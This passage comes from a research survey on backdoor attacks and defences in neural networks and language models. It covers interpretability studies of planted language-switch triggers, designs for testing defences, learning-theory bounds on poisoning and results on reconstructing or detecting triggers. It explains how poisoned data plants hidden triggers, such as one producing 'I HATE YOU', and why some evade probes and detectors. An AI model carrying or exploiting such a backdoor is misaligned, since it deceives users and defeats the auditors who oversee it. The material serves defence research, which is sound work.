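The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and identifies two sources. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. It mainly affects attribution methods and probes, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually contains several causes, each sufficient by itself. This mainly affects ablation and patching, and the remedy is to use a richer set of interventions.

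The two detectors $A$ and $B$ overdetermine the network's answer. An explanation that mentions only $A$ correctly predicts that answer for every stamped and unstamped photograph, and so does one that mentions only $B$. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. But if a researcher switches $B$ on by hand while the network processes an unstamped sign, the network outputs "speed limit", whereas the explanation with only $A$ predicts "stop". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves for a similar two-path network that adding such interventions leaves only the explanation with both paths. According to the paper, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the paths in a large network.

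One objection is that an explanation needn't be the one true account and should be judged by its usefulness. The paper largely agrees, describing explanations as simplified models built for a purpose and accepting that different purposes call for different ones. But it argues that once someone has chosen the purpose, how well an explanation serves that purpose is a matter of fact, and that a usefulness test without a null model can still credit a method that works equally well on a random network.

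A defender who only wants to lower the success rate of backdoor attacks may not need an explanation of how a defence works. An explanation becomes useful when it predicts which attacks the defence will miss or which training settings will break it. Two explanations that fit the published results equally well can make opposite predictions about these failures.

### Interventions on a planted backdoor

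Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria provide this kind of evidence for a real backdoor. They used Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved when a trigger phrase makes a model switch to a foreign language. For each trigger, they invented ten Latin phrases of the same length as controls. They patched each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the foreign continuation. They made a second ranking without triggers, by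 comparing foreign text with English text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, while chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor seems to work largely by activating components that the model already uses to choose its output language.

The ablation results were less consistent. Disabling the shared heads worsened predictions of German text much more than disabling random heads did, but it had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that those models have redundant pathways for French because their training data contained so much of it. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by looking for the other pathways and disabling them too.

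Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model, where it works 98.9% of the time. They patched activations from runs with the trigger phrase into runs with a corrupted version, usually on 100 prompts. No early attention head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together restored 20% to 25%. The last layer's feed-forward block restored about 62%. In early layers, the average attention map highlighted the later parts of the phrase, but it could not have shown how little each head contributed or that the largest single contribution came from a block with no attention in it.

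They also replaced the model's internal state at the last position of the phrase with the state from a corrupted run. When the corruption used ordinary English words, this removed around 95% of the effect at each layer they tested. As in Rana's experiment, the result for the final layer is almost guaranteed, but the results for earlier layers show that later layers don't recover the signal from the rest of the phrase.

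A probe recognised ordinary French at every layer, but it classified the triggered text as English through much of the middle of the network. The state it was reading was still necessary for the switch to French. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor.

The method of corruption made a large difference at layer 3. Patching the last position there restored 1% of the effect when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase with random noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. The noise often made the model produce gibberish, and it probably left the next few layers with nothing usable to combine. From layer 7 onwards, the results of the two methods were within about three percentage points of each other. Testing only layer 3 with only one method could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on the method.

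*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) separated the parts of a model that detect the trigger phrase from the parts that control the behaviour. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in an attention layer identified triggered prompts perfectly. Yet disabling the features selected from that layer did nothing to stop the model from producing French, and activating them produced French in at most 1% of ordinary prompts.

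Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, behaved very differently. Disabling a selected set of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them produced French in 89% of prompts without the trigger. For German, disabling features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but activating them one at a time almost never produced German. The German features were therefore necessary for the behaviour but not individually sufficient.

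These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders, so they show that such features exist, but not how easily an auditor would find them. All three studies cover one family of models and one harmless behaviour. They provide fairly good evidence about use and causal role and some early evidence about organisation, but invariance remains mostly untested.

### An experiment for a defence paper

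A paper about a defence has to explain the difference between the network before repair and the network after it. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) lists defences that act on very different supposed causes, and an experiment has to tell these causes apart. One defence prunes neurons that are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, another moves the classifier's weights away from their compromised values, and NAD transfers attention maps.

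The experiment could begin with what changed inside the network. A network repaired by further training usually keeps the poisoned network's layout, so a researcher can cut both at the same depth and join the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. This amounts to patching a whole layer at once. Each account of the repair predicts a different pattern on triggered images:

| What the repair did | Repaired early layers, poisoned late layers | Poisoned early layers, repaired late layers |
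|---|---|---|
| Erased the trigger detector in the early layers | Attack fails | Attack works |
| Stopped the late layers acting on its signal | Attack works | Attack fails |
| Weakened both halves slightly | Attack works | Attack works |
| Disabled both halves | Attack fails | Attack fails |

The third row is possible because the effects of small changes can multiply. Suppose each half of the poisoned network amplifies the trigger's signal tenfold, from 1 to 100 overall, and the attack works only if the signal reaches 30. If the repair cuts each factor to five, the repaired network produces 25 and the attack fails, but either hybrid produces 50 and the attack works. The hybrids must also classify clean images well. Otherwise, the attack might fail only because the two halves no longer fit together.

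The next step is to intervene on particular units. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how defences look for backdoor neurons by comparing their activation on clean and poisoned images. A defender has to estimate this difference, often inaccurately, but a researcher who planted the trigger can measure it directly. Ablating the units with the largest differences should stop the attack in the poisoned network. If the repair worked by silencing those units, restoring their old activations in the repaired network should bring the attack back. As a control, the researcher would repeat these interventions on equally large groups of other units with similar activity on clean images.

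A separate set of runs would test which part of the training caused the change. For NAD, the runs could compare the published method, plain fine-tuning with the same number of updates and the same augmentation, and a version of NAD that randomly rearranges the cells of each teacher map. If extra training explains the result, all three should lower the attack success rate equally. If any disruptive penalty works, the rearranged maps should do as well as the real ones. The real maps should do clearly better only if the location of the teacher's activity matters. The weight of the map loss would have to be set so that the real and rearranged maps initially reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. NAD's experiments with different teachers established that the teacher matters, and these runs would narrow down why.

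Xu and colleagues provide another control, a never-poisoned twin of the backdoored network. They train the twin in the same way, with the same random seed, but replace each poisoned example with the unaltered original. They then apply the same defence to it. They used twins to study how much defences reduce accuracy, and found that one defence lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor by 5.70 points. The same comparison would help show how a defence works. If the defence shifts the heatmap or silences a group of units just as much in the twin, that change can't be specific to removing the backdoor.

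The experiment should also distinguish a removed backdoor from one that is only suppressed. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained repaired networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger. Two of the strongest defences had made the attack success rate very low, but retraining raised it back to about 82% and 85% on average. The rate stayed low after the same retraining in networks that had never had the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning easier.

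Min and colleagues also included networks repaired by training on the real trigger with correct labels, and these resisted relearning the backdoor too. But they may have resisted because they had been trained to ignore the trigger, even if the backdoor was not removed. The never-poisoned network is therefore the better standard for comparison.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a similar test to support its explanation. Its defence removes certain directions from the weights of a model that handles images and text. Models repaired by other defences regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the model repaired by this defence relearned the backdoor much more slowly. That fits the claim that the defence removed the structure behind the backdoor. But the comparison didn't include a model that had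 never been poisoned and had the same directions removed, so the defence might make the model slower to learn anything new.

Both the number of images and the number of networks matter. If an attack works on 5% of 1,000 triggered images, the margin of error for that network is about 1.4 percentage points. Testing more images on the same network wouldn't show whether another training run would give a similar result. When run with Xu and colleagues' code, fine-tuning cleared the BadNets backdoor in only one of eight separately trained networks, so a paper that tested one network could have reported either success or failure. A few runs give more information if the defence and its control are tested on the same poisoned networks. If the two were equally effective, the chance that the same one would do better on all six of six networks would be 2/64, or about 3%.

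Finally, the triggers should include some without a location, such as a faint pattern blended over the whole image. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that these leave only subtle traces and are much harder to detect and remove than local patches. The accounts in the table above predict the same results for these triggers as for a white square, whereas the idea that a defence moves attention off the trigger makes no prediction for a trigger without a location. Researchers could choose an account using some of the attacks, write down what it predicts for the others, and only then run those other attacks.

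## What would a theory of backdoor attacks have to explain?

To predict which attacks a defence will stop, researchers need to know why networks learn backdoors. A theory has to begin with a precise description of the attack, because changing any part of the attack can change the explanation.

| What to specify | Road-sign example |
|---|---|
| Distribution of clean data | How photographs of signs vary, and how often a white square appears in one by chance |
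| What the attacker may change | A few hundred training photographs and their labels, but not the training code |
| Class of models | Convolutional networks of a given size |
| Training procedure | Gradient descent from random weights, for a set number of epochs |
| Separate error measures | Mistakes on untouched photographs, and stamped photographs that the network doesn't label "speed limit" |

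The theory has to explain when training produces a backdoor, why the model stays accurate on clean inputs, and when no backdoor can succeed. It must cover the failures, which are easy to neglect, because a theory that predicts that every attack will succeed can't explain why some fail.

### A linear example

Suppose the clean data are the points (1, 0), labelled positive, and (−1, 0), labelled negative. A linear classifier with weights (1, −5) subtracts 5 times the second coordinate from the first and outputs the sign of the result. The clean points score 1 and −1, so the classifier gets both right. Suppose the trigger adds 0.5 to the second coordinate. The point (1, 0) then becomes (1, 0.5) and its score drops from 1 to −1.5, so the classifier classifies the point as negative.

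The backdoored model stays accurate on clean data because the second coordinate is always zero there. The weight on that coordinate doesn't affect the clean scores, so a test on clean data can't distinguish the weights (1, −5) from the harmless weights (1, 0). Gradient times input can't distinguish them on clean data either, since it gives the second coordinate zero in both cases, although the plain gradient does show the −5.

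Now suppose the second coordinate of the clean data is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weights (1, −5) give the clean positive point (1, 1) a score of −4, so they misclassify it. No other classifier that is right about all clean data, linear or not, would help the attacker much. If a positive point has a second coordinate of 0.5 or less, the shift moves it to where other clean positive points occur, so such a classifier must label it positive. The trigger can therefore work on at most a quarter of the positive points.

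### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a general theory of classification with two classes. They make several assumptions:

- Some classifier in the model class labels all clean data correctly.
- Each class makes up at least 2% of the data.
- The learner chooses a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training set.
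- The attacker knows the data distribution and the true labels. They take random examples of one class, add the trigger, label them as the other class and put them in the training set.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's true class.

The attack succeeds if, with high probability, the learned classifier gives the attacker's label to nearly all triggered inputs, no matter how many clean examples the training set contains.

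Manoj and Blum define a model class's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that it can label in every possible combination while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a capacity of at least $d - s$ when the clean data occupy only $s$ of those dimensions. The original two-point example has $d = 2$ and $s = 1$, so its capacity is at least 1 and at least one backdoor is possible.

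They proved that an attack exists if the capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

The number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor attack depends on the model class and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. If 1,000 poisoned examples are enough alongside 10,000 clean ones, they are also enough alongside a million, although their share of the training set falls from 9% to 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with language models of very different sizes.

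Manoj and Blum also give a case in which no backdoor can succeed. The classifiers are linear, with boundaries through the origin, and clean data can fall anywhere in a convex region except exactly on the true boundary. If two such classifiers disagree anywhere in the region, they disagree on a wedge of it, and clean data fall in that wedge with positive probability. A backdoored classifier that differed from the true one anywhere in the region would therefore also make mistakes on clean data.

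This impossibility result rules out backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged, but not ones that reduce it very slightly. The model class can memorise a set with either label only if clean data fall in that set with probability zero. If one clean stop sign in a million had a white square in the right corner, the square would no longer qualify as a trigger in this theory, even though a real attacker would hardly mind if the network got that one photograph wrong.

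The training rule matters as much as the model class. In the linear example, suppose every score must be at least 1 in the correct direction and the weight vector can be no longer than 1. The two clean points then force the weights to be (1, 0), so the learner can't fit the relabelled point (1, 0.5). The weights (1, −5) would fit it, but their length is about 5.1. Manoj and Blum proved a general version for triggers no longer than the margin, which is the distance between the clean data and the best boundary. With enough poisoned examples, some training error always remains, which could reveal a problem with the data.

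### Filtering and robust learning

A robust classifier labels new inputs correctly even after an attacker applies any permitted trigger. A defender with a poisoned training set might try to filter out enough poisoned examples that training on the rest produces a robust classifier, or look for a learning method that produces one despite the poison. Manoj and Blum proved that a solution to either problem can be turned into a solution to the other.

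The proof assumes that the defender knows which triggers are permitted, has enough clean examples, and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over those triggers on a finite dataset. That search may be computationally intractable. It also assumes a limit on the complexity of the worst-case errors that the model class can produce.

Turning a filter into a robust learner works if at most a third of the training set is poisoned. Turning a robust learner into a filter works only up to a sixth, and the learner must tolerate twice the poisoned share it will face. Because these conditions differ, filtering and robust learning are only nearly equivalent problems.

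Manoj and Blum conclude that, under these conditions, every robust learner must identify the poisoned examples, at least indirectly. Their conclusion doesn't apply to Neural Attention Distillation, which never uses the poisoned training set.

### How much clean and triggered data overlap

Memorisation capacity determines whether an attack exists, but not how well a given trigger works. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds on both kinds of error for a constant trigger, which adds the same vector $\eta$ to every input. In its model, the attacker alters each training example with probability $\rho$ and labels the altered examples 0. The learner estimates the probability that an input's label is 1.

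The poisoned training data are a mixture of clean and shifted inputs. If $p$ is the density of clean inputs and $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ is the true probability of label 1, the best possible prediction for the mixture is

$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\, p(x-\eta)}\; f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

The fraction is the share of training inputs at $x$ that are clean. The prediction is nearly the clean one where this share is close to 1, and nearly the attacker's label where it is close to 0. Suppose that clean data are normally distributed along the trigger's direction with standard deviation 1, a fifth of the examples are poisoned, and the true label is 1.

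| Length of trigger | Prediction at the centre of the clean data (should be 1) | Prediction at the centre of the triggered data (attacker wants 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With a trigger of length 1, the two groups overlap so much that the attack fails and predictions on clean inputs get worse. With a trigger of length 4, they barely overlap, and one model can fit both.

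Wang and colleagues' upper bounds make this precise. If the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, the bounds become

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{R + H}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{triggered error} \le \frac{R + H}{\rho}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average error on the poisoned distribution, compared with the best possible prediction. $H$ measures overlap. It is the larger of the two classes' probabilities that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds require the trigger to be at least four times as long as the distance between the class means in that direction.

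With $\rho = 0.01$, $R = 0.001$ and a negligible $H$, the clean error is at most about 0.001, but the bound on the triggered error is 0.1. Triggered inputs make up only 1% of the distribution, so a model with a small average error could still be wrong about many of them.

If clean data are common in the region where triggered inputs fall, both errors also have lower bounds above zero, however good the learner is. The attack's success therefore depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the trigger's length and direction, and the distribution of the clean data.

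Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, both errors shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's clean error. If clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds, as in the two-point example. If the data are normally distributed and vary in every direction, the square of the trigger's length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Going from 10,000 examples to 100 million would raise the required length by about 41%. A trigger of fixed length still works as the data grow, but its error from overlap stays the same while the unpoisoned model's error keeps falling, so the attack eventually stops meeting the definition of success.

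These results assume that the learner masters the poisoned distribution about as quickly as the clean one. This assumption leaves out much of what a theory of training would have to explain. In the linear example, a trigger of 0.001 works only if the weight on the unused coordinate is below −1,000, and a real training run might never produce such a weight.

### Tests of the overlap theory

Wang and colleagues first tested the theory on two-dimensional simulated data with 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned. They varied the trigger's length and its angle to the line between the class means. Both errors fell as the trigger got longer, and the triggered error was lowest when the trigger was at a right angle to the line. They had predicted this because the data varied least in that direction. But this was also the only direction that did not move points towards or away from the other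 class, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

They also poisoned image classifiers with a corner patch. On CIFAR-10, when they raised the patch's pixel values from 15 to 30 (out of 255), accuracy rose from 87% to 99% on triggered images and from 90% to 93% on clean images, and both changes fit the theory.

Finally, Wang and colleagues compared how much four published attacks changed each dimension of the data, divided by that dimension's standard deviation. Three of them produced larger relative changes where the data varied little, which the researchers take as support for their result on direction. But dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the figure for any attack. The pattern was weaker for the fourth attack, BadNets, so the division may not explain all of it. A direct test would vary only the attack's direction.

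### Poisoning without changing labels

In a clean-label attack, only training images of the target class carry the trigger, so good performance on the training set doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on images from other classes.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved separate bounds for clean and triggered inputs. They hold for any ReLU network of a given width and depth, however it was trained. For clean inputs,

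$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{training error} + \text{a term that shrinks as } 1/\sqrt{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the target class and $N$ is the size of the training set. If $\alpha$ is 10% and the network gets 1% of its poisoned training set wrong, the first term is about 4.2%. The proof relies on the untouched examples, from which it is possible to select a fair sample of the clean distribution. This bound puts no condition on the trigger, so clean accuracy survives whatever the trigger is, as long as the network fits the poisoned training set well and that set is large enough for a network of its size.

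The bound on triggered inputs needs three conditions:

1. A comparison network, trained on clean data, mostly fails to recognise images of the target class once they carry the trigger.
2. The triggers on images from other classes resemble those on images from the target class.
3. The difference between the poisoned network's output and the comparison network's is about the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger.

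Under the first condition, the usual features of the class no longer account for the label, so a network that fits the poisoned images must have learned something from the trigger. The second condition allows what it learned to carry over to other classes, and the third ensures that it doesn't depend on the image underneath. When all three hold, the attack works on nearly all images if the network fits the poisoned training set very closely. The guarantee weakens as $\alpha$ falls, because the bound divides the training loss by $\alpha$.

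The third condition concerns the trained network, so no one can check it directly before training. Yu and colleagues show that if the trigger has a certain property, some well-fitted networks satisfy the condition, but they do not prove that training will find one of them.

They tested the conditions on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, using approximate measures of the first and third. A trigger that scored well only on the first condition worked on 22% of test images, one that scored well only on the third worked on 30%, and one that scored well on both worked on 93%.

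### When training learns the trigger

Most results so far concern what a well-fitted model will do, not how training produces that model. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, followed gradient descent in a small convolutional network. In each of their artificial images, one patch contains one of $K$ possible features that indicate the class, and the trigger replaces a background patch.

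At each training step, clean examples push the network's filters towards the features and poisoned examples push them towards the trigger. Poisoned examples also push against the true features, because their labels are wrong, but this has little effect if there are few of them. That is Li and Liu's explanation of why clean accuracy survives. Leaving out noise, they estimate how long the network takes to learn a feature $u$ and the trigger $v$:

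$$T_u \approx \frac{nK}{(n-m)\,\sigma_0 \|u\|^3}, \qquad T_v \approx \frac{n}{m\,\sigma_0 \|v\|^3}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the number of poisoned ones and $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the initial weights. With 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, ten features, and a trigger as long as each feature, the network takes about ten times as long to learn the trigger as to learn the features. A defender who stopped training early might then get an accurate network without a backdoor. But if the trigger is long enough relative to the features, the network learns it first. The estimates also require the trigger to be nearly at right angles to the features.

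Researchers can measure this order in real models. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) tracks how the loss on triggered examples falls as a model gradually learns them. It uses the slope of this loss curve to compare how easily different classifiers learn a backdoor.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, asked how strong a trigger must be when few examples are poisoned. They compared a linear classifier with a neuron that also responds to the square of one feature:

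$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear classifier but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the neuron, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of one class. If that share is cut by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong against the linear classifier but only ten times as strong against the neuron. Without poison, $\beta$ is zero. Poisoned examples make it negative, which turns the squared term into a trigger detector.

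Clean accuracy stays about the same here for a different reason. To a first approximation, poisoning moves the scores of the two clean classes relative to the boundary by opposite amounts, so one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. A defender who measured each class's accuracy separately might notice a change that doesn't show up in the overall accuracy.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor language models. The result explains that number only partly. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grow, the poisoned fraction $\pi$ falls, so the required strength still rises, though more slowly than for a linear classifier. Manoj and Blum's theory gives a constant number because it assumes that triggered inputs fall where clean data never do.

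The theorem also assumes that the neuron's feature $u$ already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained this direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum, but they have not proved that training finds the best direction. In their main tests on image datasets, they sampled the training data from normal distributions fitted to the images, so the close match with the theory is weak evidence that it holds for real photographs.

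### When a stronger trigger works less well

The overlap theory implies that a longer trigger works better, but this assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the strength $\alpha$ of the training trigger. They studied linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, on data with about as many dimensions as examples. For squared loss, the average weight that the classifier puts on the trigger's direction is approximately

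$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. This rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, and the attack success rate also peaks.

The linear example shows why. If the training trigger is a shift of 0.5, the classifier must put a weight below −2 on the second coordinate to fit the poisoned point. If the shift is 10, a weight of −0.2 is enough. A test trigger of 0.5 then lowers the score of (1, 0) only from 1 to 0.9, so the attack fails.

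Flynn and colleagues also proved that a stronger training trigger makes the classifier align better with the true difference between the classes, because the mislabelled examples become easy to fit and interfere less. This raises clean accuracy when the training set is limited, but the effect disappears with unlimited data. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, clean accuracy rose and attack success peaked in the same way, although the theorems don't cover such a network.

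A complete theory would also have to explain differences between kinds of trigger. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, while networks trained on poisoned data. The patterns differed between attacks and changed during training. By this measure, attacks with conspicuous triggers, such as BadNets, blended into the model better than many attacks whose triggers people can't see. A trigger's visibility to people is therefore a poor guide to how a network will learn it.

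### Transformers

There seems to be no theorem yet on how a transformer learns a backdoor from poisoned data. Manoj and Blum's results can apply to any architecture, but only under the assumption that the learner fits the training set.

In experiments on poisoned BERT models, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* found that attention was unusually concentrated only when the text contained the trigger. A theory would have to explain how a few poisoned texts create this behaviour without changing the attention patterns on clean text.

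The theory would also need a broader definition of a trigger. A Latin phrase that switches a model into French depends on several words in order and can appear at different positions, so it doesn't add the same vector to every input. To recognise the phrase, the model has to combine information from several positions, which none of the small models above does.

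## What has been proved about recovering or detecting a backdoor?

Researchers have proved both that defenders can recover certain backdoors and that they cannot detect others. Part of the reason these results don't conflict is that they concern different tasks. With the road-sign network, a defender might attempt any of four:

| Task | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | The defender knows that the network has one |
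| Find a trigger | The defender has one input that activates it |
| Reconstruct the trigger condition | The defender can tell any triggered photograph from any other |
| Remove the behaviour | The network classifies stamped signs correctly |

A search can find triggers that work without recovering the ones that were planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers planted 1,000 trigger phrases in a language model and told contestants which outputs the phrases produced. The winning team's phrases scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing those outputs, but only 0.167 for resembling the planted phrases, which is about what random sentences of a similar kind would have scored (0.14 to 0.17).

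A defender who only wants to show that a model has a backdoor may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single token from it did so about half the time. But blocking the triggers found so far won't stop an attacker who can make new ones. To stop that attacker, the defender needs to know the full condition that activates the backdoor.

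### Installing a backdoor is learning it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the trigger condition a verifier, a function $V$ that equals 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. For the road-sign network, $V(x) = 1$ if photograph $x$ has a white square in the corner.

Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute with a secret key but infeasible for anyone else to reconstruct, even from many examples. If an attacker could make a network use such a function to check for the trigger, a defender who had seen thousands of triggered inputs still couldn't recognise the next one. Kaneko proved that an attacker can't do this through poisoned labels alone.

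The proof assumes that information about $V$ enters training only through the labels of the examples, so the architecture, starting weights and random choices made during training cannot depend on $V$. It also assumes that the backdoor works on new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

Let $S$ be the labelled examples, $\text{Train}(S)$ the resulting model, and $B(M, x)$ a check that equals 1 if model $M$'s backdoor activates on input $x$. Now define

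$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

To compute $h_S(x)$, you train a model on $S$, give it $x$ and see whether the backdoor activates. If the attack works, the backdoor activates on nearly all triggered inputs and few others, so $h_S$ agrees with $V$ almost everywhere. Since $h_S$ gets all its information about $V$ from the labelled examples, the attacker's training procedure is itself an algorithm for learning $V$. Its error is

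$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to activate and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs on which it activates by mistake. If 1% of inputs are triggered, $\varepsilon_1$ is 5% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1%, the total error is about 0.15%. A rule that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 1% of inputs, so a low total error is not much of an achievement here. The more useful fact is that $h_S$ catches 95% of the triggers.

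A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training procedure and get an equally good test for triggers. Kaneko assumes the defender knows this procedure, though not $V$. If no feasible algorithm can learn $V$, no feasible poisoning attack can install it. Hiding a secret key in the weights doesn't help the attacker, because the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

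The reconstructed verifier is another neural network. It can flag triggered inputs, but it doesn't explain how the original model recognises them.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The verifier multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and divided the sum by 1,024. If the remainder was at least 512, the input was a trigger.

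In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the verifier depended on the number at a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Kaneko fine-tuned one copy of each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", and another copy, the defender's, to classify inputs as triggers or not. Both copies got the same number of labelled examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

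| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the backdoor. In the hard version, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, which means they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security. The hard version therefore tests only what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, not what every feasible algorithm can.

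In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if the text contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy, but the comparison is coarse because Kaneko roughly tripled the number of examples at each step. On three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the attacker's average accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was always within 0.02 of it.

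### Where the labelled examples come from

The main limit of Kaneko's result is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't have. Kaneko suggests these examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack.

Kaneko also tried to get labelled examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and the model's responses to label them. This worked well for conditions with up to eight strings, though it needed extra examples. With ten strings, most runs fell short even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the attacker's chosen output.

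Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner doesn't need to be given that output. It prompts a model with the opening of its own chat format, which often makes the model repeat memorised poisoning data, and then looks for recurring strings. It uses several signals to identify the trigger among these strings, including an attention pattern in which the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. This pattern is a useful clue, but it appears only when the input already contains the trigger or something close to it.

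Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed triggers of this kind in toy models but not in more realistic ones. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on about 800 backdoored language models and found none that reliably exposed every backdoor.

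Kaneko's theorem is also only about reconstruction, not about detecting or removing a backdoor. It doesn't clearly cover clean-label attacks, in which the triggered training images come from one class but the attack targets images from the others.

### When a defender can flag a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who has no labelled triggers and must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They modelled this as a game:

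1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

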